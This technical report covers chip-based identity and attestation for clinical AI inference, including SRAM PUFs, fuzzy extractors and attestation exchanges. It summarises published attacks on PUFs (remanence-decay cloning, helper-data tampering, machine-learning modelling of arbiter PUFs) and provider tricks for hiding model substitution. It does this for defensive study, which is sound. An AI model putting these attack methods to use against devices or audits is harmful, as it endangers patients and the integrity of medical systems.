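# Hardware Roots of Trust for Clinical AI Inference: Chip Fingerprints, Attestation and Device-Bound Access

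## Chip identity, attestation and the threats to clinical AI

A hardware root of trust is a component, usually a small part of a chip, that everything else in a computer relies on to behave correctly. It has to be trusted because nothing beneath it can check it. It lets a machine prove to a remote party which device it is and what software it started. Clinical AI inference means running a trained model on a patient's data, for example to flag a possible tumour on a scan. Proofs from a root of trust can be used to decide whether a model will run on a given machine, or whether that machine may call an AI service over a network.

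Security software depends on every layer below it. A flaw in the operating system can undo a well-written antivirus program, and a flaw in the firmware can undo the operating system. According to *Roots of Trust*, an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), designers put many roots of trust in hardware because malware cannot tamper with functions there. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that writes standards for security chips, defines a root of trust as a component that others trust because "its misbehavior cannot be detected" (quoted in PUFsecurity's *RoT*). Segall notes in *TPM 101*, a set of teaching slides from 2012, that buyers rely on the manufacturer's word that the chip meets the specification, so they also have to worry about the supply chain.

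The proofs use hashes, digital signatures and certificates. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different string. A measurement is a hash of software or data that a machine records before running or using it. A device with a key pair signs messages with the private key; anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. A certificate is a signed statement, usually from the manufacturer, that a public key belongs to a particular device. The key pair and its certificate form the device's identity.

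### One scanner, five parties

*From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence* uses the example of an MRI scanner whose computer runs a diagnostic model, and lists five parties with a stake in it. The paper names no hospital that works this way, so the scanner is only an illustration. Its author, Trzupek, is an executive at DigiCert, which sells certificates for this purpose.

The model vendor wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Before it hands over the decryption key, it needs proof that the machine will not let the hospital copy the weights. The hospital needs proof that the vendor cannot take its patients' scans. The device maker needs to know that nobody has altered the firmware since the scanner left the factory. A regulator that cleared one version of the model needs proof that this version is the one running. The patient, who agreed to a diagnosis, needs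 assurance that the scan will not be used as training data.

The patient's demand is the hardest to meet with a chip. Attestation can prove which program handled the scan, but this protects the patient only if the program enforces their consent and keeps the data inside the machine. Attestation doesn't cover what happens to a scan after it legitimately leaves the machine.

### Four questions about one machine

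Behind the five demands lie four questions:

- Which chip is this?
- What software did it start?
- Which model is loaded?
- Who is using it?

Confirming a chip's identity does not confirm what software it is running. A scanner can keep its original processor and key and still run altered firmware. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, warn that a device full of authentic chips may still be compromised by partial modification or a malicious substitute part. Knowing the software does not identify the chip either, because every machine with the same software produces the same hashes. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation, describe a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every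 healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A hospital likewise needs to tell its own scanners from others of the same make.

The model needs its own check because its weights are usually in a data file that the inference program reads after it starts, so swapping the file doesn't change the hashes of the operating system or the program. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore includes a separate signed report for the model. The protected environment hashes the weights once at startup, and a remote party compares the result with the expected hash. In *VECODI*, a system for running neural networks on cheap microcontrollers, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the right code on the wrong device, the wrong model on the right device, and the wrong code as separate forgeries that a checker must be able to catch.

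Chip identity and attestation don't identify the user, so a cleared model on a genuine scanner will answer anyone with an open session. Kiri and colleagues handle permission with a separate token, issued by the model provider, that can cap the number of inferences. The cap also protects the weights, since a user with unlimited queries can reconstruct a working copy of a model from its answers. Conversely, a radiologist's password verifies her identity but doesn't show whether her workstation has been tampered with.

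### Telling one chip from another

Identifying a chip requires a secret that is not copied along with its software. Designers usually store a key in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, but an attacker with physical access to the device may be able to read it. Encrypting the model's weights does not solve this problem because the device must still hold the decryption key, as Li and Merchant (2026) note in *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, a survey of 37 designs that need no new hardware.

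A physical unclonable function (PUF) removes the need for a stored key. It is a circuit that takes an input, called a challenge, and produces an output, called a response, that depends on accidental variation in manufacturing, so each chip's responses are different but repeatable. In a PUF made from static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside most processors, the challenge is a memory address and the response is the pattern of ones and zeros in the cells there when the power comes on. Tiny mismatches between transistors bias each cell towards one value or the other.

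*DUFT* (2026) describes a weak PUF as one with so few challenges that an attacker with access can try them all. SRAM PUFs are weak PUFs, and designers use them mainly to generate keys. A strong PUF has far too many challenges to try. The usual example is the arbiter PUF, in which two signals race through a row of switching stages. Each bit of the challenge sets one stage, and the response records which signal arrived first. Every added stage doubles the number of challenges, so 64 stages allow $2^{64}$, and a server can send the device a new one at each login. The name "strong" is misleading because it refers to the number of challenges, not to security. An attacker who collects enough responses from some strong PUFs can train a model to predict the rest. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020), calls weak PUFs "confined" and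 strong PUFs "extensive".

Whether a PUF can serve as a fingerprint depends on how far apart its readings lie. The Hamming distance $d_H$ between two readings is the number of positions at which their bits differ. For $K$ chips that each give an $L$-bit response $P_i$ to the same challenge, *ioPUF+* (2025) defines uniqueness as the average distance over all pairs of chips:

$$D_{\text{inter}} = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \frac{d_H(P_i, P_j)}{L} \times 100\%$$

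The ideal is 50%, because two unrelated series of coin flips agree in half their places. A distance near 100% would be useless, as anyone could get one chip's response by inverting another's. Reliability concerns a single chip. With $R_1$ as the reference reading and $R_i$ as the $i$-th of $N$ readings of that chip,

$$D_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{d_H(R_1, R_i)}{L} \times 100\%$$

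and reliability is $100\% - D_{\text{intra}}$. Ideally the distance within a chip is 0%, which gives the 100% reliability that *TroPUF* (2026) lists as the target.

Suppose a response has 256 bits and a chip's own readings differ by 5%. A repeat reading then differs from the reference in about 13 places, and a reading from another chip in about 128. A checker who accepts anything up to 64 differences will almost never reject the right chip. If the bits are independent and fair, the chance that a given wrong chip passes is below one in a hundred trillion. Real bits are not perfectly independent or fair, so the true margin is smaller.

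The laboratory figures that Li and Merchant collected are mostly in the right range. For SRAM start-up designs, the Hamming distance between chips runs from about 43% to 51%, and the distance within a chip stays below 10%. One design that overclocks a graphics processor until it makes errors reaches 55.6% between chips and 9.9% within. A processor-based design does worse, at 30.7% between chips and 8.0% within. The studies used different temperatures, voltages and numbers of chips, so their results are only roughly comparable. Hamming distance can also mislead when nearly every bit is zero. If two chips each flip 20 bits out of 1,000 and share none of them, their distance is still only 4%. For such PUFs, researchers prefer the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of flipped positions that two readings share divided by the number that appear in either.

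Every bit of a cryptographic key must be correct, so a PUF that generates keys also needs error correction, which uses helper data from enrolment, the first trusted reading. The PUF's circuit resists cloning, but an attacker who extracts the key can copy it.

### One attestation exchange

Attestation is a signed report of a device's identity and measurements, which someone elsewhere checks. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among an attester, which produces the report, a verifier, which judges it, and a relying party, which acts on the judgement. In the MRI example the scanner's computer is the attester, a checking service is the verifier, and the vendor's key server is the relying party. The device maker has given the computer a private key and a certificate. The publishers of the software have sent the verifier reference values, the hashes of approved versions. The exchange then runs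 as follows:

1. The verifier sends the scanner a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. The scanner collects its measurements. It made most of them while starting up: code in read-only memory hashed the bootloader before running it, the bootloader hashed the core of the operating system, and so on up to the inference program and, if the designers carried the chain that far, the weights.
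3. A protected part of the computer signs the nonce $n$ and the measurements $m_1, \dots, m_k$ with the device's private key, which gives the evidence $E = \text{Sign}_{sk}(n, m_1, \dots, m_k)$.
4. The verifier confirms that the certificate leads back to a manufacturer it trusts, that the signature is valid and that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares each measurement with its reference value.
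5. The verifier signs a result. The key server applies its own policy to that result and releases the decryption key or withholds it.

Because the verifier and key server are separate, only the verifier has to handle the different evidence formats that chip makers use. The key server needs to trust one verifier, and can add its own conditions, such as a list of licensed scanners.

The nonce stops an attacker from replaying last month's good report, but it dates the signature and not the measurements. A scanner that last restarted 30 days ago will sign a fresh nonce over hashes that are 30 days old. Birkholz and colleagues propose a test for a verifier that trusts the device to report elapsed time correctly:

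$$(t_{\text{judged}} - t_{\text{nonce}}) + (t_{\text{signed}} - t_{\text{measured}}) < \text{threshold}$$

The verifier's clock measures the first difference and the device's clock measures the second, so the two clocks don't need to agree. The device's state can still change just after the device signs.

Kiri and colleagues stress that ordinary attestation covers only the software installed on a machine, not what the machine then does. They add a proof of execution, which ties a particular output to the code and model that produced it. In their prototype on a development board, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07% of the running time. The design assumes that the attacker does not inject faults, modify the chip or read secrets from its power use, and it has not run in a clinical device.

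A matching hash also shows only that two files are the same. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit. A regulator's clearance could serve this purpose for a diagnostic model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a research protocol close to what a regulator would want, in which a protected environment tests a model and signs a statement linking the model's hash to its score. The Trusted Computing Group also notes that a verifier that only logs results where nobody checks them has no effect on security. Some privilege has to depend on the result, as access to the decryption key does in the MRI example.

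According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like). Attackers who break any of these can produce a false report with a valid signature.

### Where the model runs and who can touch it

Clinical inference runs in three kinds of place. One is the bedside device, such as a patient monitor or a scanner's own computer, which staff, visitors and service engineers can reach and someone may later buy second-hand. Kiri and colleagues consider this setting when they let their attacker copy an unprotected model directly from flash memory. Bedside equipment is also the oldest of the three. Trzupek describes scanners that hospitals installed years ago, some without even a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the common chip or firmware component that stores keys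 and signs measurements.

A hospital keeps its server in a locked room, and its own technicians and contractors hold the key. The hospital may consider this the safest place for the server, but for the model vendor it is the worst kind of customer site, because the party that might copy the weights has unlimited time alone with the machine. Birkholz and colleagues note more generally that someone may trust a device on their own premises but not the same device when others own it.

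In the cloud, the operator's staff can physically access the hardware, but the hospital cannot, and neither can the model vendor unless it runs its own data centre. Customers may be able to check serial numbers and the chip maker's certificate. But the Trusted Computing Group concedes that if a government forces the operator to install a compromised build, an opaque hash of that build gives the customer no useful information.

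### Four threats

- Firmware cloning is copying a device's software and stored data onto other hardware so that it passes as the original.
- Weight theft is copying a model's weights out of storage or memory in order to run them elsewhere.
- Credential theft is taking the password, token or API key (the string a program sends to identify itself to an online service) that opens an AI service.
- Model substitution is running a different model from the one that the vendor advertised or the regulator cleared.

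A key that exists only inside one chip is a good defence against cloning, because copying the chip's data does not copy its circuit. It does not stop a cloud provider from substituting a different model, since the provider's chips are all genuine. Evidence from language models suggests that the hospital would struggle to detect the switch from the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a quantized version, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7% in every comparison, no better than guessing, although the same method had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. When asked about their size or precision, the models answered correctly in fewer than 5% of cases.

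A provider can also deliberately hide a model substitution. It can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, or switch models at random on a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies random switching on a small share as the hard case for an auditor, because most answers are genuine and the provider still saves money. In a hospital, each substituted answer would be one patient's result from a model that nobody had cleared. Cai and colleagues suggest a possible remedy, the trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor isolated from the operating system that can attest what runs inside it, but the provider has to agree to use one.

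## A device key regenerated from memory cells

A device with an SRAM PUF rebuilds its secret key from the start-up pattern of its memory cells whenever it needs the key. The SRAM PUF is the most widely deployed kind of PUF. Bijnens and van der Leest (2024), in *SRAM PUF*, say that hundreds of millions of devices contain one, from small sensors to data-centre chips. They write for Synopsys, which sells the designs, and the markets they list include payments, aerospace and government but not medicine.

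### How a cell picks its value

An SRAM cell holds one bit in a pair of inverters, circuits that output the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the pair settles with one side at 1 and the other at 0. When the power comes on, both sides start from zero and begin to rise. Each inverter has a p-type transistor that conducts once the voltage on it passes a threshold. The transistor with the lower threshold conducts first and pulls its side up to 1, which holds the other side at 0. Manufacturing leaves small random differences between the two thresholds, and nobody can choose or copy them.

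A cell starts with the same value every time if its thresholds are far apart, but electrical noise decides the value if they are nearly equal. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, recorded 1,000 start-ups on each of 16 Arduino boards. On average, 85.9% of a board's cells gave the same value all 1,000 times. The start-up values were also biased, with ones making up 62.7% of the bits.

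### Enrolment and correction

A hash of the raw pattern would make a poor key, because one flipped cell changes the whole hash. Yevgeniy Dodis, Leonid Reyzin and Adam Smith published the standard remedy in *Fuzzy Extractors* (2004). A fuzzy extractor uses some public data to turn a noisy reading into a stable and uniform key. Its best-known form, the code-offset construction, relies on an error-correcting code, which is a set of bit strings called codewords. Codewords differ from one another in enough positions that a decoder can still recognise one after a few of its bits have flipped.

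At enrolment the device reads its pattern $X$, picks a random secret $S$ and encodes the secret as a codeword $C(S)$. It then stores the helper data

$$W = X \oplus C(S)$$

where $\oplus$ gives a 1 wherever two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree. The device erases $X$ and $S$. At a later start-up it reads $X' = X \oplus E$, where $E$ marks the cells that flipped, and computes

$$X' \oplus W = C(S) \oplus E$$

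This is the original codeword with a few wrong bits. The decoder corrects them and recovers $S$.

The simplest code repeats one secret bit, here seven times. If seven cells read 1011001 at enrolment and the secret bit is 1, the codeword is 1111111 and the helper data are 0100110. Later the fifth cell flips, and the reading becomes 1011101. Combining this reading with the helper data gives 1111011, and a majority vote restores the 1.

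*DUFT*, the SRAM scheme from November 2026, assumes a completely secure environment for enrolment. This assumption is necessary because anyone who copies $X$ during enrolment can combine it with the public helper data to compute $S$. Enrolling the chip again would not help, because the old copy of $X$ matches the new reading except for a few noisy bits and so also works with the new helper data. The device maker therefore has to trust the factory that programs the device, the program that takes the first reading and the random number generator that picks $S$.

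### From the secret to a certificate

The device passes the corrected secret through a key derivation function, which condenses a long, slightly predictable string into a short key that looks random. wolfSSL, a company that makes encryption software, describes a working example for ordinary microcontrollers. Its library turns the corrected bits into a 256-bit key and can add labels to derive separate keys for different purposes, such as identifying the device in encrypted connections and decrypting firmware. *FIUSE* (Cortés, Faour and colleagues) describes the usual practice of also mixing in the first program the chip runs, so that an altered program gets different keys.

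A derived key can be the private key in a key pair. In the common elliptic-curve signature schemes, a private key is a number within a certain range, and the device calculates the public key from it. On the production line, the device signs a certificate request with the private key, which proves that it holds the key. The factory's equipment adds the serial number, and the manufacturer's certificate authority signs the certificate. The certificate and the helper data are public, so the device can keep them in ordinary flash memory.

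A certificate request does not show where the key came from. A dishonest operator could generate a key pair on a laptop and request a certificate for it under a real scanner's serial number, and the certificate would look the same as a genuine one. The fuzzy extractor's security proof does not cover this step, so the certificate authority has to trust the production line, as it would for a key made in any other way.

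### Seven copies are not enough

A majority vote over seven cells fails when four or more of them flip. If each cell flips independently with probability 5%, the chance of losing one key bit is

$$\sum_{j=4}^{7} \binom{7}{j} (0.05)^j (0.95)^{7-j} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-4}$$

or about 1.9 in 10,000. A 128-bit key needs all of its bits to be right, so it fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - 1.94 \times 10^{-4})^{128} \approx 2.4\%$$

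A device that started once a day would fail to regenerate its key about nine times a year. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) gives the usual design target as one failure in a million attempts, or even one in a billion. Reaching one in a million with repetition alone takes 19 cells for each key bit, or 2,432 cells for a 128-bit key.

Stronger codes protect many secret bits together and waste fewer cells, but they can fail more often than their correction limits suggest. wolfSSL's library uses 16 blocks of 127 cells and corrects up to ten flips in each block, or 7.9% of the cells. Flips fall unevenly, so even if only 5% of cells flip on average, about one block in 18 contains more than ten flips. With 16 blocks, the device would fail to rebuild its key at 59% of start-ups. At a 3% error rate it would fail at about 2.6%, and at 1% about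 once in a million. wolfSSL has tested the library on one type of development board but does not give the board's error rate, which is needed to judge whether the code is strong enough.

According to Synopsys's own figures, reported by Bijnens and van der Leest, its error correction fails less than once in a trillion attempts on average, and less than once in a billion even when 25% of the cells are wrong.

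### What the helper data give away

In the seven-cell example, the helper data were 0100110. An outsider who sees them knows that the cells read either 1011001, with a secret bit of 1, or 0100110, with a secret bit of 0, which leaves one unknown bit instead of seven. In general, if a code turns $k$ secret bits into $n$ bits, its helper data can reveal up to $n - k$ bits about the pattern, which is six here.

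That does no harm if the cells are perfectly random, because seven bits less six leaves one, exactly the secret bit. Real cells contain less randomness. Cryptographers measure it as min-entropy, which is $-\log_2 p$ when an attacker's best guess is right with probability $p$. A cell with 0.8 bits of min-entropy is one that the attacker guesses correctly 57% of the time. Seven such cells hold 5.6 bits, and

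$$7 \times 0.8 - 6 = -0.4$$

The proof no longer guarantees secrecy, because the helper data can reveal more information than the cells contain. Koeberl, Li and colleagues (2014) call this the repetition code pitfall in *Entropy loss in PUF-based key generation schemes*. Adding copies makes the problem worse. The 19 cells that met the reliability target hold 15.2 bits, while their helper data can reveal up to 18 bits.

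A key can remain partly secret even when the guarantee is lost. Suppose the only flaw is that each cell has a 57% probability of being 1. For each key bit, the attacker picks whichever of the two candidate patterns has more ones, and is correct about 66% of the time. Each bit then keeps about 0.6 bits of min-entropy, so a 128-bit key has only the strength of a 77-bit one. The key may be weaker still if neighbouring cells also influence each other.

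wolfSSL's stronger code does better on this count. At 0.8 bits per cell, a block of 127 cells holds about 102 bits and its helper data can reveal 63, which leaves 39. The 16 blocks together keep more than 600 bits, ample for a 256-bit key. Its weak point was reliability, and the obvious cure is to use three cells for each of the 127 positions and let them vote. At a 5% error rate, this would cut failures from 59% of start-ups to about one in 20 million. But each block would then use 381 cells, which hold 305 bits, while the helper data could reveal 317. The guarantee is gone again.

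Designers have two ways around this. The first is to remove the bias with a method due to John von Neumann, which takes the cells in pairs, discards every pair whose bits agree and keeps the first bit of the others. If the cells are independent and equally biased, the surviving bits are unbiased. With 62.7% ones, as on Wang and colleagues' boards, the method would yield only about 23 bits per 100 cells. The second is to enrol only the steadiest cells, so that a simpler error-correcting code is enough. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2025) does this for battery-free sensors, using a Hamming code that corrects one flipped bit in each block. To account for the lost entropy, *DUFT* counts only stable cells as a source, subtracts what the published correction data may reveal, and reads more memory until an estimated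 128 bits remain.

### Heat, restarts and age

The error rate depends on how far the chip's temperature is from what it was at enrolment. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested this in a home-made climate chamber with 28 boards, 14 for each of two closely related microcontrollers, the STM32F401RE and the STM32F446RE. They took a reference pattern from each board at 25 °C by averaging 50 readings, then compared it with 50 new readings at each of three temperatures. The average share of cells that differed from the reference was:

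| Chip | 10 °C | 25 °C | 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| STM32F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

The highest single reading was 11.4%, from an F446RE at 50 °C. With seven cells per key bit, an error rate of 7.72% would make a 128-bit key fail about 12% of the time. The two chips come from the same product family and the same 90-nanometre process, and Zeinzinger and colleagues could not explain why one was so much noisier. A device maker therefore can't rely on results from a similar chip. The manufacturer rates both chips from −40 °C to 105 °C, a much wider range than the experiment covered.

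The team also tried to rebuild a secret from 128 memory cells. Their fuzzy extractor, set to tolerate five wrong bits, worked at 25 °C but failed at 10 °C and 50 °C. Raising the tolerance to eight bits made it work at all three temperatures but increased its helper data from 81 to 1,600 KiB. The extractor used an unusual construction without an ordinary error-correcting code, and because of this growth in helper data, the team recommends ordinary codes for real products.

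Zeinzinger and colleagues point out that resetting an ARM microcontroller generally does not cut power to its memory. The cells keep their old contents, so the firmware cannot read the start-up pattern it needs to rebuild the device's key. A brief dip in the supply voltage can have the same effect. A bedside monitor with a backup battery would have to cut power to the memory completely, or it could restart after a software crash without the key that identifies it.

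The start-up pattern becomes less stable as a chip ages. While a p-type transistor is switched on, its threshold voltage slowly rises. In a cell that keeps its start-up value, the transistor that switched on first stays on, so it gradually loses its advantage and the cell drifts towards balance. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) proposes that this drift could expose used parts sold as new, because chips whose patterns have drifted have probably been used.

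Wang and colleagues, who worked at the PUF vendor Intrinsic ID, measured the drift directly by switching their 16 boards on and off about ten times a minute for two years at room temperature. They collected about 175 million readings. The average error rate against the first day's pattern rose from 2.49% to 2.97%, and the share of fully stable cells fell from 85.9% to 83.7%. The boards remained as different from one another as before. An earlier experiment that used high heat and voltage to simulate two years of ageing found a faster rise in the error rate, from 5.3% to 7.2%.

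Two years is a short time for hospital equipment. If the error rate on these boards kept rising by the same amount every two years, it would reach about 6% after 15 years, or about 9% if it rose by the same percentage every month. Both figures may be too high, because the rise slowed after the first year. But the boards were kept in a room at a steady temperature and switched off for 1.6 seconds in every 5.4, while a scanner's computer may run warm for weeks without a restart.

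The value a cell holds while it is on also affects how it ages. If the firmware overwrites the start-up pattern with its inverse, the losing transistor ages instead, and the cell's bias towards its start-up value grows stronger. Bijnens and van der Leest report that Synopsys has a patented anti-ageing technique and guarantees reliability over a chip's lifetime.

### PUFs for hardware already in use

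Hospitals own many machines whose designers never planned for a PUF. Li and Merchant's survey covers 37 designs that a software update could in principle add to such machines. To qualify, a design had to draw its fingerprint from components built for another purpose, read it through software-controlled operations, and need no hardware changes. These criteria excluded several designs that had been labelled software PUFs but needed an extra circuit or a modified processor.

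The survey compares how long each type takes to respond and whether it can respond while the computer is running. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is a computer's main memory. Its cells leak charge, so they need constant refreshing.

| Source of the fingerprint | Response time | Works while the system runs? |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM start-up values | milliseconds to seconds | Normally no |
| SRAM errors at low voltage | about 125 milliseconds | Yes |
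| DRAM errors from rushed timing | 3–90 milliseconds | Yes |
| DRAM decay without refreshing | 1–6 minutes | In some designs |
| DRAM bits flipped by hammering nearby rows | 1–2 minutes | Yes |
| DRAM start-up values | minutes | No |
| Flash memory after repeated writing | minutes | Yes |
| Errors in overstressed circuits | microseconds | Mostly not reported |
| Motion sensors | seconds | Yes |

SRAM start-up values are fast enough for a machine that needs its key only once, at start-up. A program that needs the key again later must either keep it in memory or restart the machine. Li and Merchant consider rushed DRAM timing the most practical memory-based method at runtime, but it works only if the platform lets software change the memory's timing. The circuit-based designs are the fastest, but nobody has demonstrated one on an unmodified commercial processor.

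Most worryingly, Li and Merchant name only four designs in their survey with measurements of how much entropy remains after error correction or how much the helper data reveal, although many mention fuzzy extractors. Two of the four use motion sensors, which Li and Merchant judge unsuitable for protecting models, and a third works only under experimental conditions, leaving one that uses SRAM start-up values. For designs without these measurements, a reader can learn how often the response repeats but not how hard the resulting key would be to guess.

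### Compared with a key burned into fuses

The usual alternative is to burn a key into the chip's fuses, tiny links that the factory sets once and nobody can reset. A fused key stays in the chip when the power is off, and wolfSSL warns that an attacker can remove the chip's packaging and recover the key from the silicon. A stolen device that uses a PUF holds no key while it is switched off, only helper data and unpowered memory cells. Cortés and colleagues add that a factory may expose a stored key while installing it, or give the same key to several chips. A PUF key comes from the chip itself, so the factory doesn't need to handle it, although it could still copy the pattern at enrolment.

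The advantage largely disappears when the device is on, because the key must then be present in the device. In the software designs that Cortés and colleagues examine, the key passes through the main processor, and insecure code can run the extraction again unless the hardware prevents it. Li and Merchant describe the same weakness in software PUFs, where an attacker who controls the operating system or a device driver may be able to query the PUF repeatedly, record its responses and change the helper data. A PUF therefore protects a stolen scanner that is switched off much better than a running one infected with malware.

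Cortés and colleagues' design puts the memory cells and the extraction circuit in a separate block that software cannot read. Programs send the block a request and get back only the result. They have published the complete chip layout, ready for manufacture, but have not reported tests on a finished chip. The design uses no helper data, because its intended uses include implants with no permanent memory to store them. Instead, it reads the cells several times and takes the majority value. On boards like Wang and colleagues', a 128-bit secret would include about 18 unstable cells, so Cortés and colleagues also propose a stability score for rejecting bad chips after manufacture. Malware on the main processor could still use the block to sign messages for as long as the malware stayed on the machine, but it could not copy the key.

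### Cloning the pattern

Firmware has to overwrite the start-up pattern once it has the key, or any later program could read it. Designers assumed that overwriting removed the pattern from an attacker's reach. In 2013 Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann, in *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*, showed that this can fail. Memory keeps its contents for a moment after the power goes off, and each cell forgets at its own time. The attack needs control of the power supply and a device that fills its memory with a known value, say all ones:

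1. The attacker cuts the power so briefly that almost every cell still holds its 1. The device starts, takes this for its PUF pattern, derives a key from it and answers a query. The attacker records the answer.
2. The attacker repeats the same query with slightly longer cuts. Each time, a few more cells lose the 1 and return to their natural start-up values. After about two thousandths of a second, all of them have.
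3. Working offline, the attacker starts from the all-ones pattern, which is known, and tries small changes until one explains the next recorded answer. Each solved pattern is the starting point for the next, and the last one is the PUF's true pattern.

Oren and colleagues measured the decay on two test chips made with a 65-nanometre process. They then applied the attack to a simple login scheme with a 128-bit key and estimated that the search would take about two months on a single processor, or less with many processors running in parallel. With the simplest search method, the attack is practical only against small PUFs of a few hundred bits, but the structure of the error correction can make larger ones vulnerable.

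They suggest giving the PUF its own memory, or waiting until old contents have decayed before reading the pattern. They consider both impractical for very small devices such as medical implants, where the PUF has to share scarce memory and the chip may be unable to measure time. A bedside computer has spare memory, and a delay of a few milliseconds would not affect its use. Cortés and colleagues follow the first suggestion by giving the PUF a separate block.

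Also in 2013, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues cloned a PUF, which is supposed to be unclonable. They used a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits on a chip, to alter a second chip until it gave the same response as the first. The PUF they cloned was their own proof of concept. Bijnens and van der Leest say that security laboratories have attacked Synopsys's version with ion beams, lasers and probes without success, but they name no laboratory and cite no report. Maringer and Hiller analyse a defence that wraps the whole circuit board in a foil full of electrodes instead of hardening the chip. The device derives its key from the foil's electrical properties, and a large enough drill hole changes them so much that the device can no longer rebuild the key.

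### Tampering with the helper data

The original security proof for fuzzy extractors assumes that an attacker reads the helper data but does not change them. If a device stores them in ordinary flash memory, an attacker may be able to change them, and this could leak the key. In the login scheme from Oren and colleagues' experiment, the helper data are a list of 128 memory addresses, one for each key bit. An attacker could replace the second address with a copy of the first and resend a query that the device had already answered. The answer would stay the same if the first two key bits were equal and change if they differed. After 127 such tests, only two possible keys would remain.

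Cryptographers responded with robust fuzzy extractors, which detect altered helper data and refuse to produce a key. Becker (2017), in *Robust Fuzzy Extractors and Helper Data Manipulation Attacks Revisited*, found that the original robust construction cannot correct as many errors as real PUFs produce. The same protection cannot be added to constructions that do correct enough errors, because its proof needs a strict limit on the number of errors. Becker also presented new attacks on designs that ignore this limit. *Non-malleable Fuzzy Extractors* (2024) notes that robustness against an attacker with unlimited computing power requires a source with high min-entropy. The paper studies a weaker guarantee, under which altered helper data may still produce a key, but one unrelated to the original.

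A device maker can also protect the helper data from attackers, for example by storing them in write-once memory on the chip, or by signing them and having the start-up code check the signature. Neither measure helps if the data are lost. According to Bijnens and van der Leest, any change to the helper data, malicious or not, prevents the device from rebuilding its key. A single damaged block of flash could therefore leave a working scanner without its identity, unless the manufacturer has kept a copy of the helper data. Keeping a copy is safe because the data are public.

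## Medical sensors that log in with a chip fingerprint

A medical sensor can also prove its identity by answering a server's challenges without first turning its fingerprint into a key. This requires a strong PUF, because a weak one would soon run out of unused challenges. Before the sensor ships, its maker sends it a long list of random challenges and records the answers. At each login, the server sends some of these challenges and compares the sensor's answers with the recorded ones. The server tolerates some wrong bits because the PUF is noisy. It never reuses a challenge, so an attacker can't log in by replaying old answers.

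The method suits a small battery-powered patch because it needs no stored key, no error correction and very little computation. But each login gives an eavesdropper new examples of how the chip responds.

### Learning an arbiter PUF

An arbiter PUF's one-bit response records the winner of a race between two signals. Each challenge bit tells one stage either to keep the signals on their own tracks or to swap them. Each stage also delays one track slightly more than the other, by an amount $w_i$ that is fixed at manufacture. A swap turns a lead into a deficit, so the effect of $w_i$ depends on whether the number of swaps from that stage onwards is even or odd. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write a straight stage as $c_i = 1$ and a swap as $c_i = -1$, which gives

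$$r = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i\right), \qquad x_i = \prod_{j=i}^{N} c_j$$

An eavesdropper sees the challenge and can calculate every $x_i$. Only the $N$ weights are secret, and each response reveals whether one particular sum of them is positive.

Suppose a PUF has three stages, and an attacker has learned that $w_1+w_2+w_3$, $w_1+w_2-w_3$ and $w_1-w_2+w_3$ are all positive. A new challenge depends on the sign of $w_1-w_2-w_3$, which the attacker has never seen. But the sums are linked:

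$$w_1-w_2-w_3 = (w_1+w_2-w_3) + (w_1-w_2+w_3) - (w_1+w_2+w_3)$$

In this example from Fei and colleagues, the new sum is positive for just over 70% of chips, so three observations are enough to make a better-than-chance guess.

With more challenge-response pairs, ordinary machine learning can find weights that fit them. Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues did this for several kinds of PUF in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), and pointed out that anyone can copy the resulting program and use it to impersonate the chip. *Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs* (2012) reported a 90% accurate model of real 64-stage chips, trained on only 500 pairs. A server that sends 256 challenges per login and accepts up to 64 wrong answers would reveal 512 pairs in two logins. The model would then get about 26 answers wrong per login, so the server would accept it.

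A stricter limit stops helping once the attacker has enough data. In *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023), a model trained on 20,000 challenge-response pairs from an arbiter PUF on a programmable chip was at least 99.0% accurate. The attacker had to choose the challenges, which usually requires physical access to the device. Collecting the pairs took about 15 hours, and training took a minute at most.

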